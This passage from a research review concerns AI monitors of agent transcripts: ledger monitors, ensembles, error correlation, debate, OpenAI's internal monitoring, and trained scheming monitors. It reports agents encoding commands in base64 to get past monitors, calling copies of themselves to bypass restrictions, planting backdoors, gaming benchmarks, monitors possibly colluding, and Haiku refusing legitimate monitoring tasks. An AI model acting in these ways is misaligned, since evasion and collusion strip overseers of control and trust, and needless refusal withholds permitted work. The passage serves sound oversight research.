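| Retrieval | Pay an address ending in "thompson" | Pays one ending in "thompsom" |
| Tracking | Pay the logistics lead, whom a file identifies as Jake | Pays Olivia |
| Structuring | Not make a prohibited $9,500 transfer | Makes three transfers of $3,100 among harmless messages |
| Constraint | Pay only for the resort | Spends $500 from the dining category |

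The third is almost version B. For each bad trajectory, Yang and colleagues made a harmless twin by removing the violation or reversing the swap. Their main measure is the suspicion gap, the difference between the mean scores on a five-point scale:

Δ = mean score of bad trajectories − mean score of harmless trajectories

The ordinary monitor read the whole transcript and looked for suspicious behaviour in general. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its gap shrank as transcripts grew, to about 0 above 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues report that in transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes scored the harmless version higher than the bad one. The gap shrank most steeply for the misspelt address and the split payments. For the other two violations, it was small at every length, so transcript length can't be the main reason the monitor missed them.

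The ledger monitor used two calls. In the first, the model read the whole transcript, acting as a neutral log parser, and filled in a short form about the relevant facts. In the second, it read only the form and gave the score. Above 50,000 tokens, the ledger restored the gap to more than 1.5 for most of the violations. Yang and colleagues tested seven models from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, and the ledger helped all seven on the spending constraint. The weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the violations that took more reasoning, since a form can't help much if the model can't fill it in.

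Asking for a ledger of repeated payments instead of a judgement also avoided refusals, a problem unrelated to transcript length. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge the split payments directly, it often treated the task as a request for help with money laundering and refused to answer. It refused on every transcript of up to 40,000 tokens and on 80% to 87% of longer ones. Yang and colleagues don't give a separate refusal rate for the harmless twins, so we can't tell whether the model refused only when the transcript contained a split payment. If it did, an operator could have treated a refusal as an alarm.

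The neutral wording sometimes led the second call to give a low score, because a plain list of payments showed no sign of wrongdoing. The call received only the form and a general scoring guide, without the user's instructions, and three payments of $3,100 look ordinary if the input doesn't mention a limit. The procedure at the start of this section therefore gives the judge the instructions as well.

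A gap of 1.5 between average scores also doesn't determine how many bad runs a monitor can catch. Suppose every harmless run scores 1, while three in eight bad runs score 5 and the rest score 1. The gap is 1.5, and the monitor can catch 37.5% of the bad runs without a false alarm. If harmless runs instead score 1 or 2 equally often and every bad run scores 3, the gap is still 1.5, but the monitor can catch every bad run without a false alarm. To choose between two such monitors, a designer would still need to know their recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

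### A ledger finds what its fields ask for

The main objection to the experiment is that Yang and colleagues wrote a separate ledger prompt for each violation, knowing what it was. For the spending constraint, the model has to quote the user's restriction and check whether the agent's action respected it. For split payments, it has to list every action in a recurring group of expenses and give an exact count. The ordinary monitor's prompt includes none of these checks. That monitor is told to consider whether the agent followed its instructions, but also that actions without explicit authorisation aren't suspicious.

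The comparison therefore mixes two changes, the ledger and the advice about where to look. Advice alone can make a large difference, as it did in Xu's experiment on leaked customer data. A fairer test would give the single-pass monitor the same specific check, or use one general ledger for all four violations.

The first call also makes some of the judgements meant for the second. Three of the four forms end with the first call's verdict of "pass" or "fail", and the second call only converts that verdict into a number, since the scoring guide sets a pass at about 1 and a fail at 4 or higher. The form for split payments has no verdict, and the judge sometimes missed the problem there. The experiment is good evidence that a specific question helps, but weaker evidence that extraction and judgement should be separate calls.

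For the split payments, inserted material made up only 6% of the longest transcripts, compared with 53% to 58% for the other violations, so the four results don't measure quite the same thing. The first call also still reads the whole transcript at once, and 50,000 tokens is less than a tenth of the example run. In a 600,000-token run, it would be safer to extract facts from each chunk separately and have code join the lists. That only works for facts that a single chunk can show, such as an amount or a recipient. If the manager's approval arrived in an earlier chunk, the approval field would need information from that chunk.

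A designer who doesn't know what the violation will be can start with the kinds of action that can do harm, whatever the motive. For an office and coding agent, the ledger might record every payment, every transfer of data to an outside address, every deletion, and every change to permissions or security settings. Each row would include the step number, the exact values and the instruction that authorised the action, if there was one. The ledger would then include the payments in version B and the upload in version A, even if nobody had told the monitor to look for those in particular.

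It would still miss harm that takes some other form, so one field should stay open for anything unusual. Anthropic's summariser has a list of known harms and instructions to flag others. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list. An open field carries some of the same risk as an ordinary summary, because the model has to decide what is unusual from one chunk alone. A $4,000 payment wouldn't look unusual there, so payments need their own field.

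## Combining several monitors

A ledger that records payments can catch version B of the example run but miss the upload in version A, while a monitor that reads one chunk at a time can catch the upload but miss version B. An operator can run both as an ensemble, using a fixed rule to combine their scores into one decision. Every member of an ensemble can catch what the others miss, whereas in a cascade, a monitor that is expensive to run checks only what a cheaper one has flagged.

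A designer can vary the judgements in four ways. The simplest is to call one monitor several times and let random sampling change its answers. The designer can also change the prompt, the model, or the part of the trajectory each monitor reads (its view). These methods fix different problems. Repeated sampling only averages out a monitor's random variation, so if a model regularly rates leaked passwords as minor, ten samples will give about the same low score as one. A different model might rate the leak as more serious, but if it reads the same 20-step chunks, it still can't connect payments spread across three of them.

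Suppose half of the bad trajectories are leaks like version A and half are split payments like version B. A chunk monitor catches 90% of the leaks and none of the split payments, and a ledger monitor catches 80% of the split payments and none of the leaks. Their overall recall is 45% and 40%, but together they catch 85%. Two monitors with the same recall and independent errors would catch only 67%. Adding a second chunk monitor instead of the ledger monitor could not raise recall above 50%, because it would also miss the split payments.

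Huang, Wang and colleagues also got their best results, described in the previous section, by mixing views in this way. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and others in which an agent spread a covert task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Monitors that just received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious build-up caught it.

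### Any alarm or a majority

Now take three monitors that each have 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent and an alarm from any one of them counts, the combined rates are

recall = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

If at least two of the three have to flag the trajectory, they are

recall = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

false-positive rate = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

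If the three monitors' errors are independent, a majority vote improves both rates. If the monitors always make the same errors, both rules give 70% and 1%, the same as a single monitor, and the operator pays for two extra monitors without any benefit.

Real monitors fall somewhere between these cases. In a simple model, the monitors give one shared verdict with probability c and otherwise decide independently. The correlation between any two monitors' errors is then c.

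| Correlation | Any alarm: recall | Any alarm: false positives | Majority: recall | Majority: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 2.97% | 78.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 90.5% | 2.48% | 76.3% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 1.99% | 74.2% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.00% | 70.0% | 1.00% |

A majority vote is attractive mainly because it removes false alarms, but even a modest correlation between monitors destroys much of that benefit. In the earlier example with 99,990 harmless trajectories, one monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms. A majority vote of three monitors would raise about 30 if they were independent, but about 515 if their correlation were 0.5.

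The any-alarm rule looks better in the table than it should, because it allows more false alarms than a single monitor. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, each of three independent monitors would need a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of about 0.33%. If that cut each monitor's recall to 50%, the three together would still catch 87.5%. A majority vote would allow looser thresholds. Each monitor could have a false-positive rate of 5.9%, and the vote would still flag only 1% of harmless trajectories.

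### Models from different companies share mistakes

The main question is therefore how much the errors of real models overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm (33% expected by chance) and 42% on HuggingFace (13% expected by chance). The overlap was larger for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also larger for accurate models, even when different companies made them.

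A yes-or-no monitor has only one way to be wrong about a trajectory, so for an ensemble the useful question is how often two monitors are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Two independent monitors with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time. If the measured share is 94%, then k is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A designer should calculate k separately for bad and harmless trajectories, because harmless ones are so common that pooling the two would hide any overlap in the missed bad trajectories.

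Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but recent ones seem to follow the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The difficulty of the pairs doesn't explain this well, because adjusting for how hard weaker models found each pair barely changed the correlation among the frontier judges.

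A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n, and a correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The three frontier judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 1.8 independent ones. n_eff measures only lost information, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

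Agreement among language-model judges is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the relation between short texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main dataset, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

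The best single judge roughly equalled Kohli's panel on one dataset and beat it on two others. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. A designer without labelled data may still have reason to use a panel, because the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and the designer wouldn't know which to keep. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

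None of this evidence involved agent transcripts. It shows that models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors, but a designer still has to measure how much the errors of particular monitors overlap. Average performance doesn't reveal that overlap. Storf and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitors for scheming, but the three could have missed exactly the same trajectories or entirely different ones.

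### Ensembles on coding-agent transcripts

The closest evidence is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed credentials and unauthorised deletions into coding sessions, producing 2,904 trajectories. Sixteen models then read each trajectory in full and scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10.

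Averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging several scores from one model. Repeated sampling cancelled random noise but left each model's bias in place, and the largest models gave such stable scores that resampling them helped little. Even with small models, calling a second model was almost always better than calling the same model twice.

Apollo Research also compared residuals, the differences between a model's scores and the reference scores. Residuals correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and up to 0.76 between GPT models, but the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's rankings of the trajectories were closer to each other than to the reference ranking. Every winning ensemble of two or three models included models from more than one company.

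Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the best single model, Opus 4.8, raised the rank correlation with the reference scores only from 0.90 to 0.92, at about twice the cost. The true gain is probably smaller, because Apollo Research chose the best ensembles on the same data it used to score them. The reference scores also came from a process that combined several models, which may favour ensembles. Rank correlation doesn't measure how many more bad trajectories an ensemble would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

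Two of the sessions show when averaging helps. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline (reference score 8). In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design (reference score 2).

| Monitor | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
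| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |

Using a variety of models helps only if at least some of them can tell the cases apart. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 average 4.5 on both sessions, so that pair can't separate them, however different the two models are. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro average 6.0 on one session and 3.7 on the other, so that group can.

A designer shouldn't simply take the highest raw score, because GPT-5.5 scores more severely and would decide the outcome in both sessions in the table. One remedy is to replace each score with the share of harmless trajectories that the same monitor scores at least that high. A 7 from a severe monitor might then become 4% and a 7 from a mild one 0.2%, so the rule can compare them.

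The evidence on changing only the prompt is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges but still outperformed every individual member. However, Hossain and colleagues found that, on one of their datasets, pairs of judges that shared a prompt style or a model family overlapped no more than other pairs did.

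Changing the question in a monitor's prompt can matter far more than rewording it, but the new question has to be a good one. Pramod and colleagues' two prompts about prompt injection produced different errors, but counting an alarm from either one would be much worse than using the better prompt alone, because the question about intent leads to alarms on most of the harmless runs.

### Adding up evidence without counting it twice

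Counting votes ignores how strong each monitor's evidence is. A more exact rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a score occurs on bad trajectories than on harmless ones. For a monitor i that gives score s_i, its logarithm is

ℓ_i = log [P(s_i | bad) / P(s_i | harmless)]

If the monitors' errors are independent, both on bad trajectories and on harmless ones, these logarithms add:

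log-odds that the trajectory is bad = log-odds before monitoring + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃

The sum above gives a strong monitor more weight than a weak one, and it counts a monitor's failure to flag a trajectory as evidence that the trajectory is harmless. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to monitors that block actions. For any permitted miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio of all the available information. The sum equals that ratio only when the monitors' errors are independent.

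Wrongly assuming that monitors' errors are independent can greatly overstate the probability that a trajectory is bad. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 is bad, and three monitors, each with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, all raise an alarm. Each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.01, or 70. If the errors are independent, the combined ratio is 70³, or 343,000, and the probability that the trajectory is bad is 97%. If the monitors always give the same verdict, the combined ratio is only 70, and the probability is 0.7%. At a correlation of 0.5 in the simple model above, the probability is about 1%.

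The risk is greatest when the monitors read the same text. One harmless passage that looks alarming, such as a security tool's log, can set off all three, and the formula then counts it as three separate pieces of evidence. An automatic response that requires 95% certainty would trigger even though the trajectory is almost certainly harmless.

A designer can check for this by counting how often each combination of verdicts occurs. In 1,000 harmless trajectories, three independent monitors would almost never all flag the same one, while monitors that overlap completely would do so about ten times. If the overlap is substantial, the designer can fit one statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to all the scores. This usually gives redundant monitors less combined weight than the simple sum does.

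The designer can also use the sum only to rank trajectories, rather than as a probability, and set the alarm threshold on complete harmless trajectories as before. The false-positive rate will then be right even if the weights are wrong, as long as future trajectories resemble the test set. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so weights measured on one agent may not suit another. Replacing the agent is therefore a reason to measure the weights again, even if the monitors stay the same.

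### Debate, and why a judge can do better with less text

Models in an ensemble can also take different roles. In debate, one model typically argues that the agent misbehaved, another argues that it didn't, and a judge decides. In interrogation, the monitor asks questions before reaching a verdict. *No One Monitor Fits All* compares five monitoring strategies, including versions of both, across five models and two types of task. The best strategy depended heavily on the model and the task. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 with blind debate, in which the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and not the trajectory. GPT-5 needed only to read the trajectory directly.

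GPT-4o's AUC without the debate was at most 0.69, given the size of the gain and the maximum possible AUC of 1. The debate therefore improved a monitor that was doing poorly. The weakest monitors may not benefit most, though, since GPT-4o-mini improved less under every strategy. If the debating models can't find the evidence, the judge gets little useful information from them.

Blind debate also had the highest average across all five models, although its judge has strictly less information than one that reads everything. An ideal judge would never do better with less information. As *What Can Be Enforced?* explains, extra information never worsens the best achievable trade-off between misses and false alarms, because an ideal judge can ignore whatever doesn't help.

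Language models can't reliably ignore text they are given. On tasks that tested for reward hacking, judges that saw the agent's reasoning were sometimes misled by it, presumably because an agent that exploits a scoring rule can describe the exploit as a clever solution. Length probably also hurts judges that read the transcript, since monitors miss many attacks in long transcripts. In a blind debate, the debaters search the transcript and the judge compares a few paragraphs.

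In version B, the accusing model might point out that steps 60, 150 and 240 each pay the same supplier $4,000 for one $12,000 invoice. The defending model might reply that every payment was under the $10,000 limit. A judge that reads only this exchange and the user's instructions has enough information to flag the run. But if the accuser misses the payment at step 60, the judge has no way to find it.

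A judge that never sees the trajectory also can't tell whether an accusation is true, and the accuser has to argue for guilt even when the agent did nothing wrong. Quotations reduce this problem because ordinary code can check that each quoted passage appears at the step the debater names. One of Pramod and colleagues' monitors uses quotes without arguments. One model call picks out quotes from the transcript, and another scores only those quotes. They adapted it from work by Arike and others (2026), who also found that monitors often do better when they are given less information.

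Before adopting debate, a designer should compare it with an ensemble of direct readings that makes the same number of model calls. A three-call debate that beats one direct reading might not beat three by different models. For a monitor at least as capable as GPT-5, it makes sense to start with direct reading and add debate only if tests show a gain.

### OpenAI's monitors for its own coding agents

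In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The main monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning and tool calls. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups. OpenAI sends the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

The monitor caught agents encoding commands in base64 to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming by that point. It also reported that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had raised independently, along with others they hadn't. Catching the incidents employees raised is an easy test, because an agent trying to hide something will be harder to catch than one whose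 behaviour an employee happened to notice.

A monitor built on the newest model might share the blind spots of agents built on the same model, or choose not to report their misbehaviour. In a public discussion of OpenAI's monitoring system, one of the OpenAI researchers behind it agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it, and added that OpenAI runs several different monitors, including older models, on every trajectory. The most capable models still do most of the monitoring, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI mainly sees is an obsession with completing the task, which gives a monitor no particular reason to cover for the agent.

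Some evidence supports the worry about shared blind spots. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others, and all nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. The experiment tested quiz answers rather than misconduct and involved no collusion. But it suggests that using a monitor closely related to the agent could lower recall somewhat, even if the monitor isn't deliberately overlooking misconduct.

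An older monitor can therefore be useful even if it is worse. If the main monitor misses 30 of 100 bad trajectories, a near-copy with the same recall and an error correlation of 0.8 would catch about 4 of those 30, while an older model with only 40% recall but independent errors would catch 12. The older model would also add more false positives. If each monitor has a 1% false-positive rate and the correlations are the same, the combined rate rises to about 1.2% with the near-copy and about 2% with the older model.

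Hossain and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of only the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed group was more accurate than those three (71.3% versus 68.0%).

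Weak monitors can outvote a strong one when a majority decides. An operator who adds older models mainly to guard against shared blind spots would do better to let each one raise an alarm by itself, at a strict threshold. Giving them a different view, such as the transcript without the agent's reasoning, would also help. Text that persuades one monitor to approve the run may well persuade others, but only if they receive it.

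## Improving a monitor by prompting or training

The designs so far leave the monitor model unchanged and vary what it reads or how its scores are combined. A designer can also improve the monitor itself by changing its instructions or weights. There are four ways to do this, each needing more labelled data than the last. The amounts below come from the experiments in this section and are only a rough guide.

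| Choice | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| Write a definition of the behaviour | A few cases to check it against |
| Try several prompts | About 1,000 labelled transcripts to rank them |
| Optimise a prompt automatically | The same, plus a separate set to reveal overfitting |
| Fine-tune a model | From 1,000 to over 150,000 labelled examples, and a model whose weights the designer can change |

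### Defining the behaviour and labelling examples

Storf and colleagues call their monitors constitutional because the work starts from a written definition, or constitution. Theirs covers scheming, which they summarise as an AI model deceiving people about its actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals. Behaviour must meet both conditions to count as scheming. An agent that makes the three payments in version B because it misread the approval rule breaks the rule but deceives nobody, so a monitor that follows this definition should clear it. An operator who wants the monitor to flag that run needs a wider definition.

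Real scheming is too rare to supply examples, so Storf and colleagues had models write 2,000 transcripts, half of them containing scheming. In their first method, STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole transcript in one reply. Claude Sonnet 4 rates how realistic it is, and Gemini rewrites it until the rating reaches 7 out of 10, usually within three or four attempts. In one of these transcripts, an agent removes duplicate questions from a safety benchmark but always keeps the easier version, which makes the models it is testing look safer than they are. In the second method, Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent, with or without a secret goal, and another copy invents the tool results.

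If a model labels transcripts just by reading them, it may miss the same cases as the monitor, and the hardest examples then drop out of the data. Storf and colleagues avoided this by giving the labelling model the agent's secret plan, so it only had to check whether the agent had carried it out.

Storf and colleagues labeled the test set without using a model. The set contains 7,500 runs from ControlArena, a collection of environments in which agents execute real code, with 1,500 runs from each of five settings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of the runs. In the bad half, the agent received a hidden side task, such as adding a backdoor account to a cloud system. The researchers deleted that instruction before the monitor read the transcript. A program checked whether the side task had succeeded.

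About 49% of the agents with a hidden task failed at it, and the study excludes those runs. The program couldn't label them because an agent that tried and failed can leave the system in the same state as one that ignored the instruction. Excluding them makes the remaining labels trustworthy, but the results don't measure how well a monitor catches failed attempts, which an operator would also want to know. Failed attempts could be easier to spot because the agent was clumsy, or harder because it did very little.

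### What a sweep of 15 prompts achieved

Storf and colleagues collected 15 prompts. Six frontier models each wrote two from the definition of scheming, and the researchers wrote the other three. They tried every prompt with three monitor models and kept the combination that did best on each set of artificial transcripts, STRIDE and Gloom. On the ControlArena runs, the combination chosen on STRIDE had a partial AUC of 0.866 and the one chosen on Gloom had 0.853, compared with 0.1 for chance. So a designer can choose a useful prompt without any real examples of the misbehaviour.

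About 1,000 transcripts were enough to rank the prompts. With larger samples, the order hardly changed.

The format of the monitor's answer mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on artificial transcripts, a single yes-or-no answer had a partial AUC of 0.27. Averaging five such answers raised it to 0.50, but a single score from 1 to 10 reached 0.905 at a fifth of the cost. A designer should choose the answer format before working on the wording.

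A monitor can give the same transcript different scores on different runs. Storf and colleagues ran several monitors three times over each dataset and found that this variation was small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of transcripts. Scoring more transcripts is therefore a better way to compare two prompts than scoring the same ones repeatedly.

Some prompts that seem to improve a monitor only make it flag more often. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 3,010 answers to question-answering, coding and reasoning tasks, half of which were misbehaviour. It compared a direct question with two other prompts, one that required the monitor to quote evidence and one that gave it a few labelled examples first.

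| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Misbehaviour caught | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64% | 32% | 32 points |
| Quote evidence | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Labelled examples | 82% | 48% | 34 points |

The examples slightly increased the difference between the two rates, and the demand for quotations reduced it, although both alternatives look like large improvements in the first column alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both alternatives caught more misbehaviour than the direct question but reduced the difference.

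### When more optimisation stops helping

Storf and colleagues then tried to improve on the prompts from the sweep, first by hand. They grouped the monitor's mistakes by theme and looked for another monitor that had judged those cases correctly. They added that monitor's reasoning to the prompt at five strengths, from a hint to a strict rule, and kept the version that did best on separate validation transcripts. They repeated this process up to three times.

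Two automatic optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, were also used. GEPA uses a model to study the failures and rewrite the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. Both need each answer marked right or wrong, so they optimised accuracy at a threshold of 5 rather than partial AUC.

These methods helped when they started from a one-line prompt. When they started from the best prompt in the sweep, performance on the test runs mostly stayed flat or fell. The only significant gain came from refining a prompt by hand on the STRIDE transcripts. Among the prompts that Storf and colleagues recommend, the one with the highest test score, 0.895, was also refined by hand, starting from a single line, though that score is partly luck because it is the highest of many.

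The drops look like overfitting, where a prompt becomes tuned to quirks of the artificial transcripts that real runs don't share. One prompt from GEPA has separate rules for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment. Those rules might help with artificial cases from the same fields, but they are of little use for judging an agent that edits cloud configuration files.

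Long lists of instructions also have a more general problem. Telling a monitor to be more suspicious of deleted files, for example, makes it more suspicious of every transcript in which an agent deletes something. Storf and colleagues found that fixing one kind of mistake often caused another. Their good monitors still missed agents that openly mentioned a suspicious action but described it as harmless or gave a plausible technical reason for it.

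In one small trial, more realistic data didn't produce a better monitor. A monitor optimised on 1,000 separate ControlArena runs, using a prompt search and one round of refinement by hand, reached only 0.81 on the test set, no better than the monitors chosen on artificial transcripts. This suggests that artificial data isn't the only thing limiting these monitors' performance.

A reasonable procedure is to have several models and people write prompts, rank the prompts on about 1,000 labelled transcripts, and stop there unless a separate test shows that further changes help. The separate test also matters for ledger prompts, which can look better than they are when their author already knows the violation.

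### Fine-tuning a monitor

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make it more likely to give the correct answer on labelled examples. In principle, it can correct one kind of mistake without changing the instructions for every other case. Storf and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, because the providers of frontier models rejected their scheming data.

Fine-tuning Kimi on the same 2,000 artificial transcripts gave it a partial AUC of 0.907 (95% interval 0.897 to 0.916) on about 6,700 of the ControlArena runs. The prompt sweep had already raised Kimi's partial AUC by 0.19, and the interval for the best prompt was almost exactly the same, so fine-tuning gave no measurable improvement over choosing a good prompt.

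The training targets may explain part of this. Every harmless transcript had a target score of 1 and every bad one 10. At the highest learning rate, about 87% of the model's scores on validation transcripts were soon either 1 or 10. A monitor like that can't rank the doubtful cases, and adjusting the threshold has little effect. Storf and colleagues used a much lower learning rate and regard the pilot's results as a lower limit on what fine-tuning can achieve. A designer could try graded targets that reflect how suspicious each transcript is.

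Scores also varied widely between settings, which the overall figure doesn't show. The fine-tuned model scored 0.99 on AgentDojo, where the agent works with email and bank accounts, but 0.74 on RogueEval, where the agent tampers with code that oversees AI models. The best prompt scored almost the same as the fine-tuned model on each.

### What training on one kind of misbehaviour teaches

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on a much larger set of 153,581 examples. Their benchmark has three categories. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In sycophancy and bias, a model adopts a wrong answer because something in the prompt suggested it. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in the task's scoring.

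Yang and colleagues needed a different source of labels for each category. For harmful answers, they reused human preference ratings, and for code, they used secure and insecure solutions to the same task. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if the model had answered correctly without the suggestion and switched to the wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, two reviewers had to agree on each label. Specification gaming takes the most work to label and is probably the closest to what an operator fears from a capable agent, so it is a good test of whether training on the easier categories carries over.

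Training a monitor to catch one kind of misbehavior mostly doesn't help it catch others. After training on insecure code, the model's miss rate on new insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false positives, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on all the data left it missing 70% of specification gaming, which wasn't in that data, compared with 49% for the original model. Training on sycophantic answers gave low miss rates on almost every test, but only because the model flagged 64% to 93% of harmless answers.

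A higher miss rate doesn't always mean that a monitor has become worse at telling the cases apart. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, and their figures for specification gaming in code show what happened:

| Qwen3-8B | Gaming caught | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| After training on insecure code | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

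Before training, the model could barely distinguish gaming from honest work. Training made it flag far less of both, so most of the apparent loss comes from a stricter threshold rather than a lost ability to tell them apart. But the trained monitor misses 90% of gaming cases, and because it answers only yes or no, the designer has no score for setting a lower threshold. The examples are single answers to single requests, so they are weaker evidence about agent trajectories.

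### Trained trajectory monitors and frontier models

Several teams have trained monitors on whole agent trajectories. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and a set of over 100,000 artificial trajectories, of which about 52% passed quality checks. For each trajectory, the team's software independently samples a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a resulting harm from fixed lists. A planning model turns these into a task and a series of steps. Other models then write a trajectory in which the agent either falls for the risk or handles it safely. The label comes from this plan, and further checks confirm that the trajectory matches it.

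The team tested the models on ATBench, a benchmark it built with a similar process but different tools. The papers give precision and recall rather than false-positive rates, but the rate follows from them:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (bad trajectories / harmless trajectories)

The 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG had 95.6% recall and 90.5% precision on 250 bad and 250 harmless trajectories, so its false-positive rate was 10%. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) gives results on a newer ATBench with 497 unsafe and 503 safe trajectories. The table shows rates calculated the same way for both versions.

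| Monitor | First ATBench: recall | First ATBench: false positives | Newer ATBench: recall | Newer ATBench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before AgentDoG training | 53% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 96% | 10% | 89% | 61% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B-U | – | – | 76% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 1% | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 18% | 79% | 41% |
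| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 87% | 40% |

No frontier model in the first test had a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, but an operator could reach that rate by sending a random 32% of trajectories to GPT-5.2 and the rest to Gemini 3 Pro. This mixture would have a recall of about 86%, so AgentDoG's 96% is a real advantage on this test, despite the model's small size.

The same AgentDoG model lost this advantage on the newer ATBench, where it flagged 61% of the harmless trajectories. GPT-5.2's performance also dropped, but by less, while Gemini 3 Flash was right about 76% of the time on both versions. One possible reason for AgentDoG's drop is that it had learned to recognise the risks in its training data and flagged trajectories that contained similar ones, even when the agent had handled them safely.

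*AgentDoG 1.5* uses only about 1,000 training examples, with GPT-5.4 writing the reasoning for each. To choose them, the team took a small set of trajectories with a right and a wrong verdict for each. From these it calculated g_guard, the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to favour the right verdicts. Each candidate example z then received the score

s(z) = g_z · g_guard

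where g_z is the gradient from training on z. A high score means that training on z should push the weights in the wanted direction, and the team kept the highest-scoring examples.

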